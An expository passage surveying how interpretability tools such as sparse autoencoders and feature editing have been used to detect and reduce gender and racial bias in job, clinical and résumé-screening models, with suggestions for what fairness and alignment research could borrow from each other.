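Interpretability has had the most thorough trial. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Mu and Chen applied to clinical notes, to find features a person could interpret. Someone then reviewed the features that most affected the classifier and deleted those unrelated to the job.

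This almost ended the classifier's reliance on gender. It worked as well as deleting the 55 features that mattered most for detecting gender, which the researchers had identified using a balanced set of biographies. The result is promising because a developer whose training data contain a shortcut may have no balanced set.

But the method depends on a person recognising which features are irrelevant. That is easy when a gender feature affects a job classifier. The method would not have helped with the care-management tool, because past surgery and specialist visits were sensible evidence of future cost. The fault was the choice to predict cost, and deleting features does not change what a model is trained to predict.

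Much of the later work uses the biographies to evaluate interpretability tools. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the deletion step and measures an autoencoder's quality by how well the deletion removes the bias. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with a faster method that needs fewer features. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini built a tool for inspecting text classifiers. Two of them work at Capital One, an American bank, but their example is a classifier that sorts news articles by topic.

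Clinical notes have been much harder. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied two versions of Gemma, a text generator, answering yes-or-no questions about patients. They found a feature that responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Artificially strengthening this feature raised the share of patients the model classified as likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

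Finding the feature was more useful than deleting it. When the models wrote imaginary case histories of cocaine abuse, deleting it cut the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%. On more realistic questions about patients' risks and pain treatment, deleting the race features changed the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. Telling the models to ignore race reduced the racial gap in four of five tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is mixed up with medical details in real notes, which would make it hard to remove race without damaging those details.

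In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked generative models which job applicants to interview, using résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. The models showed very little bias when given simple prompts with an instruction to avoid it. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants.

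For the models whose internals they could edit, the researchers found the direction in which the numbers differed between groups and moved every applicant to the midpoint. If v is the model's list of numbers for a token, u is a direction of length 1 and b is the midpoint, the corrected list is

v − (v·u − b)u.

The remaining bias was always below 2.5%, including when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. The correction generally did little damage to the models' other abilities. It made the models treat matching résumés alike, but this does not show that they chose the best applicants.

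These two studies edited different models in different ways, so they do not show that résumés are easier to correct than clinical notes. Both also used text generators, so a hospital with a fine-tuned encoder would have to test the method again.

Learning from human feedback has a shorter record with these classifiers than with chatbots. *FIND* (2020) showed people the words that activated each feature of a text classifier and switched off the features that most of them considered irrelevant. This reduced gender bias in classifying biographies but unexpectedly increased it on two datasets of abusive comments, because many features detected abuse and gender together and people kept them. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gender, 18 of 30 on average, which reduced the bias on most measures. Collecting more human opinions may therefore not help if people cannot separate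 the useful part of a feature from the harmful part.

Allocation research has methods similar to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. HateCheck's test cases for moderation are one example. For triage, clinicians could write emergencies in slang or bury them in a refill request, and see which ones the classifier misses. They should also test it on real messages, because generative models did much better on scripted hazards than on real ones.

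### What each field could borrow

Methods have already moved between the fields. The correction that Karvonen and Marks used on text generators derives from earlier attempts to erase gender and race from word embeddings and encoders. Roytburg and Miller propose a transfer in the other direction, using interpretability tools for detailed audits of deployed systems.

Fairness researchers could also routinely build models with a known fault and check whether an auditor can find it. An audit that misses a planted fault gives little reassurance about unintended ones. Isley and colleagues did something similar when they added a measured bias to admissions scores.

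Alignment researchers could learn at least as much from work on labels. Developers train many chatbots with reward models, which are scoring models too. These models use people's preferences between answers as a proxy label, and that label can also be wrong. Raters may misread a dialect, as the annotators of toxic comments did, or prefer a confident answer to a correct one. A developer can look for such errors by comparing the ratings with independent evidence, such as whether the advice in an answer turned out to be right.
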